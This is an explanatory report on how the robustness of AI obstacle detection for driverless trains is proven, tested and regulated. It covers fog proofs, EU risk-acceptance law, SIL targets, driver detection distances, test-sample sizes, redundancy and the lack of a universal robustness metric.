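A better approach is to describe the disturbance by a few physical quantities and prove robustness over their range. Brighter light, for instance, raises both pixels in the example by the same amount. The score depends on the difference between them, so it stays at 0.2 unless a pixel reaches its maximum value. Fog multiplies that difference by *t*, the share of light that gets through, so the score becomes 0.4*t* − 0.2. If *t* is at least 0.6, the score is at least 0.04 and the network is robust. In the earlier fog example, with *β* = 0.01 per metre, this proof would cover distances up to 51 m.

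Engineers could compare a result like this directly with the ODD. For a real network, they would also need the distance to every point in the image, and any errors in the fog formula would carry over into the proof. The proof would not cover any droplets that real fog leaves on the lens.

The 2026 competition includes several proofs about physical changes, all on a small scale:

- **Camera movement:** The best tools proved 93 of 100 cases and refuted six, for images of 32 by 56 pixels. The movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. That rotation shifts the view by less than 2 mm at a distance of 400 m, so it tells a railway nothing about a camera that has slipped in its mount.
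- **Slanted digits:** Researchers placed a second network in front of a classifier to slant handwritten digits by a variable amount. Several tools solved all 72 cases, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples.
- **Distance to a vehicle:** One network draws a small road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The best tools proved that the two distances matched closely enough in eight of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12.

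In the last two benchmarks, the proofs cover only images that the first network can generate. They may not apply to real scenes, because of the same reality gap that affects simulated tests.

Smoothing can also deal with physical changes to the scene, such as a rotation. *COMMIT* (2024) uses it to calculate a lower bound on IoU under such changes for detectors that combine several sensors. The method divides the range of the change into small intervals, certifies each one and reports the lowest result.

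### Should a railway leave attacks out?

The safe.trAIn project left attacks out of its tests because its risk analysis rated them very unlikely. Schnitzer and colleagues add a second reason, calling the benefit of testing and hardening a network against attacks "questionable even among academia".

The judgement that attacks are unlikely is plausible for tiny pixel changes, because an attacker would need access to the data passing between the camera and the computer, and anyone with that access could disrupt the train more simply. But Schnitzer and colleagues also exclude patterns that someone places in the camera's view, which require no access to the train. Zhuo and colleagues cite research on physically plausible objects designed to mislead driving networks, and list missed detections among the effects of attacks.

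The likelihood of an attack is also harder to estimate than that of a random fault. Engineers can estimate how often fog occurs from weather records, but they can learn little from past records about what an attacker will do. A pattern that works against one train may also work against every other train with the same network. A judgement made before approval could become outdated as soon as someone publishes a new attack.

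Schnitzer and colleagues cite only Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017) for their doubts about hardening. That paper showed that one well-known defence gave little protection against stronger attacks, and it proposed using those attacks to test future defences. This supports doubting untested defences more than leaving out the tests. The accuracy figures from the 2026 competition are better evidence for the project's position, because if hardening made a train's detector much worse on ordinary images, it could cause more deaths than it prevented.

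Studying the worst case is useful even if nobody attacks the system. In its contribution to the competition, Collins Aerospace calls assessing a network's robustness a crucial step in showing that an aircraft function does nothing unintended. A proof that covers every change to the input up to a certain size also covers sensor noise up to that size.

EU law treats robustness and security as separate duties. Schnitzer and colleagues quote the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which required "an appropriate level" of robustness for high-risk systems and, in the same sentence, cybersecurity. The final Act (2024) requires such systems to address certain threats where appropriate, including inputs designed to make a model err. This requirement does not apply directly to trains covered by the EU's rail interoperability law, but the Commission must take it into account when it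 writes new rules under that law. The EU's NIS 2 Directive (2022) separately requires larger railway companies to manage the risks to their information systems.

The words "where appropriate" allow a reasoned decision not to harden a network. But the experts who approve safe.trAIn's argument for leaving attacks out need not include a security specialist, who would be best placed to judge whether an attack is unlikely.

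## How much robustness is enough, and how many tests would show it?

Nobody can yet prove that a full-size detector works in fog, so a railway has to rely mainly on tests. It needs to know what failure rate is acceptable and how many tests would show that a system stays below it. European law sets no acceptable failure rate for perception systems, but it prescribes how a railway can justify one.

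### Three ways to justify a risk

EU Regulation 402/2013 contains the Common Safety Method for risk evaluation and assessment, which applies to control and signalling equipment on mainline trains. Tagiew and Balaji expect it to cover a vision system that replaces the driver. A railway can show that a risk is acceptable in any of three ways:

- It follows an accepted code of practice, such as a safety standard that covers the hazard.
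- It compares the new system with a reference system, a similar one that has proved acceptably safe in use.
- It estimates the risk explicitly, from how often a hazard occurs and how severe the consequences are.

No code of practice is available for train perception. Thomas and Conrad found no universal rules for safety-critical machine learning in any industry. EN 50716, the railway software standard, mentions AI but gives no guidance on certifying it.

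A reference system must have similar functions and interfaces to the new system, and must work in similar operating and environmental conditions. Driverless metros don't meet these requirements for trains on open track, so the human driver is the remaining reference. Tagiew and Balaji report a consensus that a colour camera is similar enough to the human eye. If a system's sensors are too different for the comparison, the railway must show at least the same level of safety in another way.

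*Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles* (Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues, 2022) concludes that EU law in practice requires obstacle detection to be at least as safe as a driver. It applies a principle called GAME, a French acronym for "overall at least equivalent". The word "overall" might allow a system to be worse than a driver by day if it is better at night. The paper also points out that EU rules refer repeatedly to the existing level of safety without defining how to determine it.

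Explicit risk estimation needs more data, including, according to Tagiew, the timetable, the brakes, the route's geometry, the probability of obstacles and the consequences of hitting them. The estimated risk must be below 10⁻⁷ per hour for accidents with one death and below 10⁻⁹ per hour for accidents with more deaths.

### Why the published targets differ

Railway engineers often express a target as a safety integrity level (SIL). In the signalling standard EN 50129, a SIL 1 function must have fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4. Another kind of target is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a function fails when the train needs it.

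One of the targets below comes from *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023), a study led from the University of Bremen.

| Figure | What it applies to | Named in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 to SIL 3 | Selected automated driving functions, with SIL 3 in exceptional cases | Thomas and Conrad |
| 1% probability of failure on demand | The safe.trAIn project's safety objective | Thomas and Conrad |
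| 10⁻⁷ per hour (SIL 3) | Missed obstacles on freight trains at up to 120 km/h | Gleirscher and colleagues |
| SIL 4 | Eventual level for obstacle detection, to match other onboard control equipment | Rosić and colleagues |
| 10⁻³ per hour | Assumed rate of human error | Thomas and Conrad |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. To convert a probability of failure on demand into an hourly rate, engineers multiply it by the number of obstacles a train meets per hour. If a train meets one obstacle in 1,000 hours, a 1% failure probability gives 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, about the limit for SIL 1. Gleirscher and colleagues assume two demands a day, counting degraded sensor data as well as obstacles. At that frequency, a 1% failure probability gives 8 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, far too high for any SIL.

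Analysts also disagree about how much protection the rest of the railway provides. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) warns that failures of automated driving functions could kill several people. But it sets the functions' SILs only after allowing for other safeguards, such as automatic train protection, which independently prevents speeding. A person on open track usually has no comparable safeguard, so this allowance does less to lower the SIL required for obstacle detection.

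How much robustness is enough also depends on the assumed consequences of a collision. Gleirscher and colleagues justify SIL 3 by noting that a collision endangers fewer people on a freight train than on a passenger train. That argument does not account for people outside the train, such as a car driver stranded on a crossing.

A high SIL is also hard to reach with a neural network. Rosić and colleagues note that some standards advise against using AI for functions above SIL 1. The researchers suggest introducing AI obstacle detection on trains that still have staff on board, so that developers can improve it before seeking approval at a higher level.

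### How far ahead drivers see

If the driver is the reference, the railway has to know how well drivers perform. Tagiew and Balaji collected the following median detection distances from German field experiments. The last column gives the highest speed from which a train braking at 1 m/s² could stop within the daytime distance.

| Object | By day | At night | Stops by day from |
|---|---|---|---|
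| Person | 240 m | under 60 m | 79 km/h |
| Person in a safety jacket | 400 m | under 60 m | 102 km/h |
| Passenger car | 300 m | under 60 m | 88 km/h |
| 2 m² rectangle, 30% contrast | over 750 m | 180 m | over 139 km/h |
| 2 m² rectangle, 8% contrast | 500 m | under 60 m | 114 km/h |
| 0.4 m² rectangle, 8% contrast | 240 m | under 60 m | 79 km/h |

At 130 km/h, a typical driver sees a person far too late to stop, even by day. At night, the train would have to be travelling at 39 km/h or less to stop within the 60 m available. Darkness shortens the distance at which drivers detect a person by more than three-quarters, so drivers are not robust to darkness in the sense used for neural networks.

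Individual detection distances also vary widely around the median. In Russian field tests, drivers detected an adult-sized target at 323 m on average, but individual distances ranged from 147 to 600 m. The average for a child-sized target was 186 m. Medians from Japanese accident records are much shorter, at 60 m for trees and 30 m for fallen rocks. Accident records leave out the obstacles that drivers saw in time, so these medians probably understate how far away drivers can detect obstacles.

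In the stabling trial described earlier, Europe's Rail measured a detection range of 50–70 m for people in daylight. The drivers in the German experiments saw people from about four times as far by day, but from no further than 50–70 m at night. A comparison with "the driver" therefore means little unless it specifies the light and the object.

### How many collisions drivers avoid

Seeing an obstacle does not always prevent a collision. *Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024) estimates how often drivers prevent collisions, using accident records from one European region. This is difficult to estimate because railways record collisions but seldom record obstacles that a train avoided.

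They solved this by assuming that drivers can never stop in time at night or in curves. Every obstacle there leads to an accident, so the accident rate in poor visibility equals the rate at which obstacles occur. If obstacles are equally common in good visibility, then

share of collisions avoided = 1 − (accident rate in good visibility / accident rate in poor visibility)

Trains covered 41.55% of their distance in good visibility, meaning by day on straight track, but only 33.72% of the 611 usable accidents happened in those conditions. Relative to distance, the accident rate was 0.3372 / 0.4155 = 0.81 in good visibility and 0.6628 / 0.5845 = 1.13 in poor visibility, so it was 28% lower in good visibility. If drivers avoided no collisions in poor visibility, as the method assumes, they avoided about 28% of collisions in good visibility and 12% overall.

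The 95% confidence interval for the 28% runs from 15.7% to 39.8%, and it covers only chance variation in the accidents. Errors in the assumptions could move the estimate either way:

- Drivers can sometimes stop in time at night or in a curve, especially from low speed. The study's threshold for a curve is a radius of 10 km, and such a track bends away from a straight line by only 4.5 m over 300 m. If drivers avoid some collisions there, the true share is higher than estimated.
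- Collisions with wild animals are among the most frequent accidents in the records. If more animals are on the track at night, part of the higher accident rate has nothing to do with visibility, and the true share is lower.

Rosić and colleagues' survey of 68 train drivers in Serbia gives a very different impression. The drivers reported 53 collisions with people and 255 near misses. By that count, 83% of dangerous encounters with people ended without a collision. But someone stepping aside when the horn sounds counts as a near miss, while Lahneche and colleagues define a success as stopping before the obstacle. The survey also relies on drivers' memories of careers that averaged almost 22 years.

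The accident records also help interpret the assumed human error rate of 10⁻³ per hour. They contain 921 accidents in about 25 months, on a network with roughly 700 train trips a day. If a trip lasts 1.5 hours, as Lahneche and colleagues assume, that is about 1.2 accidents per 1,000 hours. Including the 12% of potential collisions that drivers avoided, a train met an obstacle about once every 760 hours.

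The target of 10⁻³ per hour, which Thomas and Conrad consider comparatively demanding for a perception system, is demanding only if obstacles are frequent. With one obstacle every 760 hours, a system could miss three-quarters of them and still meet the target. In the Bremen study, where obstacles are far more frequent, the target would permit a failure probability of 1.2%.

Drivers avoid only about 30% of collisions in good visibility, but that figure doesn't justify a detector that finds only 30% of obstacles. Many of the collisions were unavoidable because the train was too close or too fast. A driver who brakes late may still reduce the force of the impact, which is why Lahneche and colleagues want automated trains to detect obstacles at longer range. Thomas and Conrad conclude that researchers need to reconsider how they use the driver as a reference.

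### Simulator data and DIN SPEC 91516

Simulators may provide better measurements. *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation* (Cogan, Bosch and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 43 qualified drivers sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube, 90 or 180 cm wide, on or near a straight track. The cube's size, its contrast with the background and the train's speed significantly affected reaction time.

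Tagiew and Balaji describe the public dataset of 711 responses from these experiments. The published figures do not include how often drivers missed a cube altogether, so nobody can calculate a probability of failure on demand from them. Some routes had eight cubes in about half an hour, and drivers who expect an obstacle every few minutes are probably more alert than those who meet one every few hundred hours.

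DIN SPEC 91516 is meant to give such measurements a common basis. It contains the metrics mentioned earlier, methods for measuring them, and sample results. DIN (2024) issued a plan for the specification in May 2024, and the specification itself followed in July 2025. DIN (2025) lists it as current and offers it free of charge.

DIN states that the document excludes performance values for authorising driverless operation, so it does not say how well a system must perform to gain approval. It also has less standing than a full standard, because the procedure behind it does not require all interested parties to take part. Tagiew and Balaji hope that it will become one, and that the simulator data will help to set the performance targets.

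### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose a railway adopts safe.trAIn's target of 1%. Each test is an encounter, meaning one complete approach to one obstacle, and the system fails if it does not detect the obstacle in time. Tagiew's metric, which is based on detection distance, could define "in time".

If a system's failure probability is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails at least 1% of the time therefore has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a failure (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). If a system does get through all 299, engineers can state with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 1%.

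If the system fails once, 299 encounters are no longer enough. The chance of at most one failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

which first falls below 5% at *n* = 473. The railway has to decide before the test how many failures to allow. If it simply continued after each failure until the figures looked good enough, the real confidence would be lower than 95%.

These numbers apply to one set of conditions. The track detector's requirements include six groups of conditions, and testing each at five severities makes 30 combinations, which would take 30 × 299 = 8,970 encounters.

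A plan that allows no failures is also likely to reject a good system. The last column below shows the chance that a system passes all 30 tests if its true failure probability is 0.1% throughout, a tenth of the allowed maximum.

| Failures allowed per combination | Encounters per combination | Total encounters | Chance that the good system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 8,970 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 473 | 14,190 | 8% |
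| 2 | 628 | 18,840 | 46% |
| 3 | 773 | 23,190 | 78% |

If the test allows no failures, the system would need a failure probability of about 6 in a million to have a 95% chance of passing. A fair test would therefore need well over 20,000 encounters.

A fleet of 200 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year accumulates a million hours a year. With one obstacle every 760 hours, the fleet would take almost seven years to reach 8,970 encounters in ordinary service, and very few of them would happen in the densest fog. Staging the encounters would be quicker, but at ten minutes per approach it would still take 187 eight-hour days, even if the right weather were always available.

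Hourly targets are even harder to test directly. To show a rate below 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour with 95% confidence, the fleet would have to run for 30 million hours without one. That would take 30 years if the fleet ran a total of one million hours a year.

The same formula shows that the driver experiments could establish little about rare errors. Each combination of conditions in the simulator dataset has 15 to 25 responses. Even if the drivers missed no cube in 25 attempts, this would rule out only miss rates above 11%.

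### Why video frames do not count separately

The formula requires independent encounters, so 299 frames of one approach to one person are not enough, although a camera that records ten frames a second produces that many in half a minute. Successive frames show the same person in the same clothes, against the same background and through the same dirty lens. If the detector misses the person in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next.

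Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. For groups of *m* frames whose results have a correlation of *ρ*, it is

total number of frames / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Thirty approaches with 300 frames each give 9,000 frames. If *ρ* is 0.9, the effective sample size is 9,000 / 270, or about 33, so the test provides little more evidence than 30 single images would.

Separate approaches can be dependent too. If they all take place on one test track with the same ten actors, the results may not apply to other people or places. Similarly, developers could get 8,970 tests by adding all 30 combinations of simulated weather to the same 299 recordings, but a kind of obstacle missing from the recordings would be missing from every test.

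### Rare situations that always fail

Even a large and independent sample can give false reassurance if engineers look only at the average. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) warn in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* that purely statistical measures may overlook rare situations in which a system consistently performs badly.

Suppose 0.5% of the people a train encounters use a wheelchair, and the detector misses all of them but finds everyone else. Its overall failure probability is 0.5%, which meets the 1% target. In a test of 299 random encounters, there is a 22% chance that no wheelchair user appears and the test finds no failures. A larger test would measure the 0.5% accurately but still pass a detector that misses every wheelchair user.

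Thomas and Conrad describe a possible remedy in which developers divide the ODD into many small parts called micro-ODDs, such as a wheelchair user on a level crossing in light rain. They check that the training data properly represents each micro-ODD and test each one separately. However, the number of tests rises quickly. Ten types of obstacle in each of the 30 combinations would make 300 micro-ODDs. At 299 encounters each, they would need 89,700 encounters, even with no failures allowed.

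### The Bremen risk assessment

A system can use redundancy to reach a strict target without testing that target directly. Gleirscher and colleagues calculate the risk for a driverless freight train that combines several imperfect detectors.

The basic module has two channels, each with its own camera and computer. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. If either reports an obstacle, the module does too. It therefore misses an obstacle mainly when both channels miss it, though the model also accounts for faults in the component that combines their outputs.

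From published results, they conclude that neither kind of channel currently has an error probability below 2%. For their main example they assume 4%. If the errors are independent, both channels fail together with a probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. With two demands every 24 hours, one module has a dangerous failure rate of

0.0016 × 2/24 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

This is over a thousand times the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, about half of what its own inputs give.) The design therefore uses three modules and brakes the train unless all three agree that the track is clear. All of them must now miss the obstacle, which gives

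0.0016³ × 2/24 = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is almost 300 times better than the target. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that such a system could already reach an acceptable hazard rate with cameras alone.

The result depends almost entirely on the six channels being independent. Separate cameras, computers and power supplies make it plausible that hardware faults are independent. For bad weather, the study assumes that at least one channel in a module recognises a badly degraded image, such as one showing only dense fog, and stops the train. It does not cover lighter fog, in which the images still look usable but every channel makes more errors.

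The invented figures below show how much this matters. Each channel still misses 4% of obstacles on average, and the channels are independent within each type of weather.

| Weather | Share of encounters | Missed by each channel | Chance that all six miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 2% | 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Light fog | 10% | 22% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The chance that all six channels miss an obstacle is now about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from fog. With two demands a day, the dangerous failure rate is 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nine times the target. Lack of robustness thus undermines redundancy, because the same weather weakens every channel at once. Such dependence is realistic, since all four detectors in the Chengdu experiment lost about half their score in the dark.

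Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test for independence. They identify the pixels essential to each channel's answer and check whether the two sets are statistically related. If they are, the developers retrain or redesign the network. But two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss a person in dark clothing. A more direct test would compare their errors on the same obstacles, separately for each condition.

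They also suggest a way to search for obstacles that a network never recognises, based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random picture cards someone must buy to complete a set. For 100 equally common cards, the average is 519. Developers would sort the images that the network recognises into classes, then draw random obstacle images from a large database until every class has appeared. They would continue drawing long enough to reveal any missing class of a given size.

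Gleirscher and colleagues prefer this method to counting errors, which needs very large samples when errors are rare. However, to be 95% confident of finding even one example of a class that makes up 1% of obstacles again takes 299 independent draws. The method also cannot reveal an obstacle that is missing from the database.

The design could cause many unnecessary stops, because a false alarm in any of the six channels brakes the train. To keep the whole system within one false emergency stop per 10,000 hours, the limit cited by Tagiew, each channel could raise at most one false alarm per 60,000 hours or so. The study does not calculate this rate.

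Redundancy also raises a legal difficulty. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that EN 50129 accepts it as protection against random hardware faults, but not against errors a network has learned. They propose certifying the system under ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products.

### Thresholds that experts have to set

A target of 1% still leaves experts to decide whether it applies to the average over all conditions or to each condition separately.

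Experts also have to translate the target into the scores that developers measure, such as a minimum IoU in fog, and there is no general formula for doing so. Developers could record full approaches to obstacles in fog and look for the IoU below which the system starts to react too late. This evidence would support the threshold only for that system, and collecting it would require some of the encounters that the test was meant to avoid.

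Existing rules for drivers can provide a starting point. H and colleagues cite a British requirement that signals be visible for 4 to 8 seconds before the train passes them. At 125 mph, that is 220–440 m. A railway could require a camera to read signals from the same distance, though the rule does not cover detecting people.

Drivers' knowledge is harder to turn into numbers. Rosić and colleagues found that drivers usually just sound the horn for a railway worker on the track, because they expect the worker to move in time, but start braking from far away for a small child. Some drivers also judge the danger from a person's body language. A single detection distance for "people" would not reflect these differences, and separate thresholds for workers and children would require the detector to tell them apart.

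Experts can also be tempted to adjust their judgement to fit the results. In a simulator study, H and colleagues asked a railway professional to weight information such as speed and signals for each stage of a journey. Software using these weights predicted the correct control inputs about 5% more accurately in most stages. The researchers fine-tuned the weights to get the best results, which is reasonable when building a model but not when setting safety thresholds.

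## Why is there no universal robustness metric, and could there be one?

Experts setting a robustness threshold for a train can choose from dozens of metrics, including recall at a fixed confidence, IoU for each condition, detection distance and certified accuracy. No metric works across all perception tasks, sensors and operating conditions, and none has a threshold that railways and authorities agree on.

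Conventional software has something closer to a universal metric. Thomas and Conrad explain that standards such as EN 50716 usually require developers to check how much of the source code their tests have run. If a program brakes on one signal and coasts on another, the tests have to run both branches. This check works for any hand-written program but is of little use for a neural network, which performs almost the same calculations on every image, so processing a single random image can run most of the code. Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. Even for ordinary software, the check measures how thorough the tests are, not how safely the program behaves.

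### Enough methods, but no agreement

Zeller and Schnitzer conclude that existing methods can show that lack of robustness is sufficiently under control, but Tagiew reports that rail has no widely accepted performance metric to connect its safety requirements with the work of AI developers. Slides by safe.trAIn (2025), the project Zeller and Schnitzer describe, list robustness among the points still unclear and state that rail has no safety standard for AI perception.

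These statements mostly concern different questions. One project can choose mean IoU for its track detector, set a minimum score for fog and test against it, while another does the same with recall. Both methods work, but nobody can tell from the results which system is more robust.

The conflict is over what "sufficiently" means. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that it may be unclear how a concern affects the safety of the whole train, so experts have to set the thresholds by judgement. The project can therefore show that a detector meets its threshold, but not that the threshold is high enough. For robustness tests, they cite *A.I. Robustness*, the survey that calls robustness ill-defined. Existing methods can measure robustness well enough within a project, but they do not establish how much robustness a train needs.

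### Different outputs and different railways

A track detector outputs a mask or a set of lines, an object detector outputs boxes, and a distance estimator outputs metres. Testers can express each result as a percentage of its clear-weather score, but the same percentage loss can do more harm in one task than in another. A 10% loss of IoU may mean slightly ragged rail edges, whereas a 10% loss of recall means the detector misses people it would otherwise find. Metrics can give conflicting results even within one task, as LineAP and ChamferAP do for rails.

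Testers can avoid this problem by scoring what the whole system does. *GWMDriveVLA* compares driving models of very different designs by scoring the path each one plans for the next four seconds from 0 to 100. A train has fewer possible actions than a car, mainly braking and sounding the horn, so a common score for them should be easier to define.

However, small differences in behaviour can change such scores sharply. In one scene, six plans from the same model differed by less than half a metre, but two scored about 87 and four scored zero because they left the drivable area. A train score that measured only whether the train stopped in time would have the same flaw. At 130 km/h and with the deceleration used earlier, a system that detected a stranded car at 653 m would pass and one that detected it at 651 m would fail, although the second train would hit the car at only about 5 km/h.

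Differences in operational design domain (ODD) are a harder obstacle to overcome. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain SystemComponents* describes a system for trains running without passengers at up to 40 km/h. The developers exclude level crossings, as well as collisions with other trains, which they assume the signalling system prevents. A universal test that included cars on crossings would penalise this system for failing at a task it never has to perform, but a test that left them out would not be enough for a regional line with level crossings.

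Every railway could still apply the same formula to its own ODD, but the scores would not be comparable. Tagiew points out that results on his metric depend on the obstacles in the test data, the train's speed, the camera's frame rate, the track geometry, the time of day and the weather. A system that finds 95% of obstacles by the time they are 500 m away on an easy line may be worse than one that does so by 400 m on a difficult line.

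### Rankings that change with the weather

A universal metric would be less necessary if the best model in one condition were also the best in the others. Testers could then choose a model on clear images and measure only that model in fog. *GWMDriveVLA*, published in November 2026, provides a test of this idea for cars. It ranks 11 models on clean images and again under nine simulated disturbances, and compares the rankings with a measure called Kendall's *τ*:

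*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Eleven models form 55 pairs. Snow reversed the order of the models in 17 pairs and left the other 38 unchanged, so *τ* = (38 − 17) / 55 = 0.38. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

| Disturbance | *τ* | Pairs reversed, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.85 | 4 |
| Overexposure | 0.85 | 4 |
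| Dimming | 0.82 | 5 |
| Motion blur | 0.82 | 5 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.78 | 6 |
| Image compression | 0.71 | 8 |
| Fog | 0.64 | 10 |
| Rain | 0.60 | 11 |
| Snow | 0.38 | 17 |
| Average score over all nine | 0.78 | 6 |

The clean ranking of the models is a good guide to their ranking under noise and overexposure, but not in snow, where OneVL rose from seventh place to second and AutoVLA fell from sixth to last. Averaging over all nine disturbances hides most of this change, because only six pairs of models switch order between the clean and average rankings.

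Some of the reversals may be due to chance, since several models have almost the same clean score, but AutoVLA's fall is too large to be due to chance. It trailed DriveBase+, the benchmark team's best model, by 1.8 points on clean images and by an average of 11.0 points across the clean images and the nine disturbances. The figures do not transfer to trains, because the weather was simulated and the models plan paths for cars. But they show that a robustness ranking based on one disturbance can be wrong for another.

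The robustness ranking of two models can also change with the strength of a single disturbance, so it can depend on which strengths a benchmark includes. Under light blur, an earlier model called DriveBase lost 0.06 points and ReCogDrive-8B lost 0.25. Under heavy blur, DriveBase lost more than ReCogDrive-8B, 5.32 points compared with 4.41.

Physical units such as millimetres of rain an hour would make the severities less arbitrary. They would not produce a single score, though, because two models' curves can still cross. A railway would have to compare the models over the range of weather on its own lines.

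Developers could also train their models specifically for a fixed universal test. When the *GWMDriveVLA* team added blurred and dimmed images to a model's training data, its average loss under those two disturbances fell from 2.20 points to 0.38. In one training run, its loss under three other disturbances fell by 0.61, almost entirely because it performed better under motion blur, which resembles the blur in its training data. A score based on blur and dimming would have greatly exaggerated the general improvement.

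### Weights and the rest of the train

Any single score needs weights for the different conditions, and these weights determine the order of models whose ranking changes from one condition to the next. A model that is best in every condition comes first whatever the weights are. DriveBase+ had the highest score on clean images and under each of the benchmark's five main disturbances, two of which were in its training data. It therefore ranks first among the tested models however those six scores are weighted.

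Even an undisputed robustness score for a model would not determine the risk of the train that uses it, because the rest of the system can compensate for the model's errors. Thomas and Conrad list several ways to do this: a conventional program can check the network's output, several different networks can vote, a monitor can detect unfamiliar images, and the software can compare detections with a map.

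Suppose detector E misses 20% of obstacles in fog and detector F misses 5%. E's train has a monitor that detects 95% of the situations in which E would miss an obstacle, and slows the train enough to prevent a collision. The train with E fails to react in 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of encounters, while the train with F, which has no monitor, fails in 5%. A rule that no detector may miss more than 10% of obstacles in fog would reject E and accept F, although the train with E is safer.

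Better engineering can deal with incompatible outputs and arbitrary severity scales, but ODDs, priorities and system designs will still vary because railways differ. A single threshold for a model's score would therefore be too strict for some trains and too lax for others, even if everyone agreed on the metric.

### A unified score for trajectory prediction

Researchers have nevertheless tried to combine robustness results into a common score. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) does so for software that predicts how road users will move. The researchers split about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes in three different ways, each time into "seen" scenes for training and validation and "unseen" scenes for testing. Depending on the split, the unseen scenes were those with the most irrelevant road users (which the researchers then removed), the most safety-relevant situations,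 or unusual road layouts.

For each error measure *m*, the score compares a reference model's error with the tested model's error on both sets of scenes:

score = average over *m* of √(*ρ*seen × *ρ*unseen), where *ρ* = reference error / model error

A ratio above 1 means the model makes smaller errors than the reference. The square root of the product is a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when a model does well on one set and badly on the other. Navarro and colleagues then average the scores over the three kinds of shift.

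What the score measures depends on the reference. For "quality", the reference is a naive model that is given no information about the map or other road users. For "stability", it is the same model trained and tested on a random split of the scenes. The table shows both scores, averaged from the published results for each shift.

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
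| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The two rankings are nearly opposite, with eight of the ten pairs reversed. The naive model is the most stable, partly because it has little performance to lose. Its stability is above 1 only because of the third shift, where many of the unseen roads are straight and the model's errors are smaller than on the random division. Stability therefore also depends on how easy the test scenes are.

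Navarro and colleagues keep the two scores separate, so their unified score does not show which model is the most robust overall. Quality alone can also be misleading. The next table breaks down Wayformer's quality score for the first shift.

| Error measure | Ratio, seen scenes | Ratio, unseen scenes | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final position, with a penalty for low confidence | 4.14 | 3.84 | 3.99 |
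| Final position | 4.68 | 4.33 | 4.51 |
| Average position | 5.23 | 4.53 | 4.87 |
| Predictions that miss the true path | 1.61 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Predictions that collide with another road user | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Average | | | 3.10 |

Wayformer's predicted paths collide with other road users more often than the naive model's, but its large ratios for position outweigh this. AutoBot had the lowest collision rate of all the models under every shift, but it has the lowest stability. Both scores would mislead a railway that cared most about collisions.

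The scores also have no physical meaning, so a quality of 2.80 cannot be compared with a safety target. They would change with a different reference, and Navarro and colleagues call the choice of reference an open problem. A very simple reference, such as assuming that every vehicle keeps its speed, would be easy to interpret but so weak that the scores would reveal less about how models differ. None of the three shifts involves weather.

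A railway could use the human driver as the reference, but combining the ratios into one score could still hide a weakness. Suppose a system detects people at 120 m both by day and at night, while drivers detect them at 240 m by day and 60 m at night, roughly the medians from the German experiments. The ratios of the system's distance to the driver's are 0.5 by day and 2 at night, and their geometric mean is 1. The system would be rated equal to a driver, although it detects people at only half the driver's distance in daylight.

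### A common protocol with local thresholds

Railways could instead agree on how to test and report robustness, and set the required values separately. A common protocol would fix how to describe the ODD, which obstacles to use, how to measure the weather and how to count false alarms. The result would be a table or a set of curves for each condition.

Differences in scoring procedure can outweigh differences between models. Some developers let their driving model propose several paths, use the correct answer to pick the best one, and report its score. *GWMDriveVLA* found that choosing the best of six paths in this way raises scores by 0.90 to 1.34 points, while the five best earlier models scored within 0.83 points of each other. The benchmark therefore scores one path per model and gives every model the same altered images.

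Obstacle detection could go a step further, because a common formula can produce the local thresholds. If the software and brakes take a total of *r* seconds to respond, a train has to detect a stationary obstacle at a distance of at least

*d* = *vr* + *v*² / 2*a*

With *r* = 2 seconds and *a* = 1 m/s², the threshold is 291 m at 80 km/h and 724 m at 130 km/h. Suppose tests show that, in rain of 5 mm an hour, a system detects 99% of people by the time the train is 400 m away, at an acceptable rate of false alarms. That is good enough for a line run at 80 km/h, but on a 130 km/h line the railway would have to limit speed in such rain to about 95 km/h.

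This is the closest thing to a universal metric that seems achievable, but someone still has to decide whether 99% is enough. Like any measure based on distance, the formula does not suit obstacles that appear suddenly, or curves where no camera could see far enough. Developers would also have to translate the required distance into a minimum IoU for their track detector.

If thresholds are set locally, a manufacturer might have to satisfy a different authority in each country, and a railway under commercial pressure might choose lenient values. A shared formula would reduce both problems by limiting the choice to a few visible quantities, such as the share of obstacles and the rate of false alarms.

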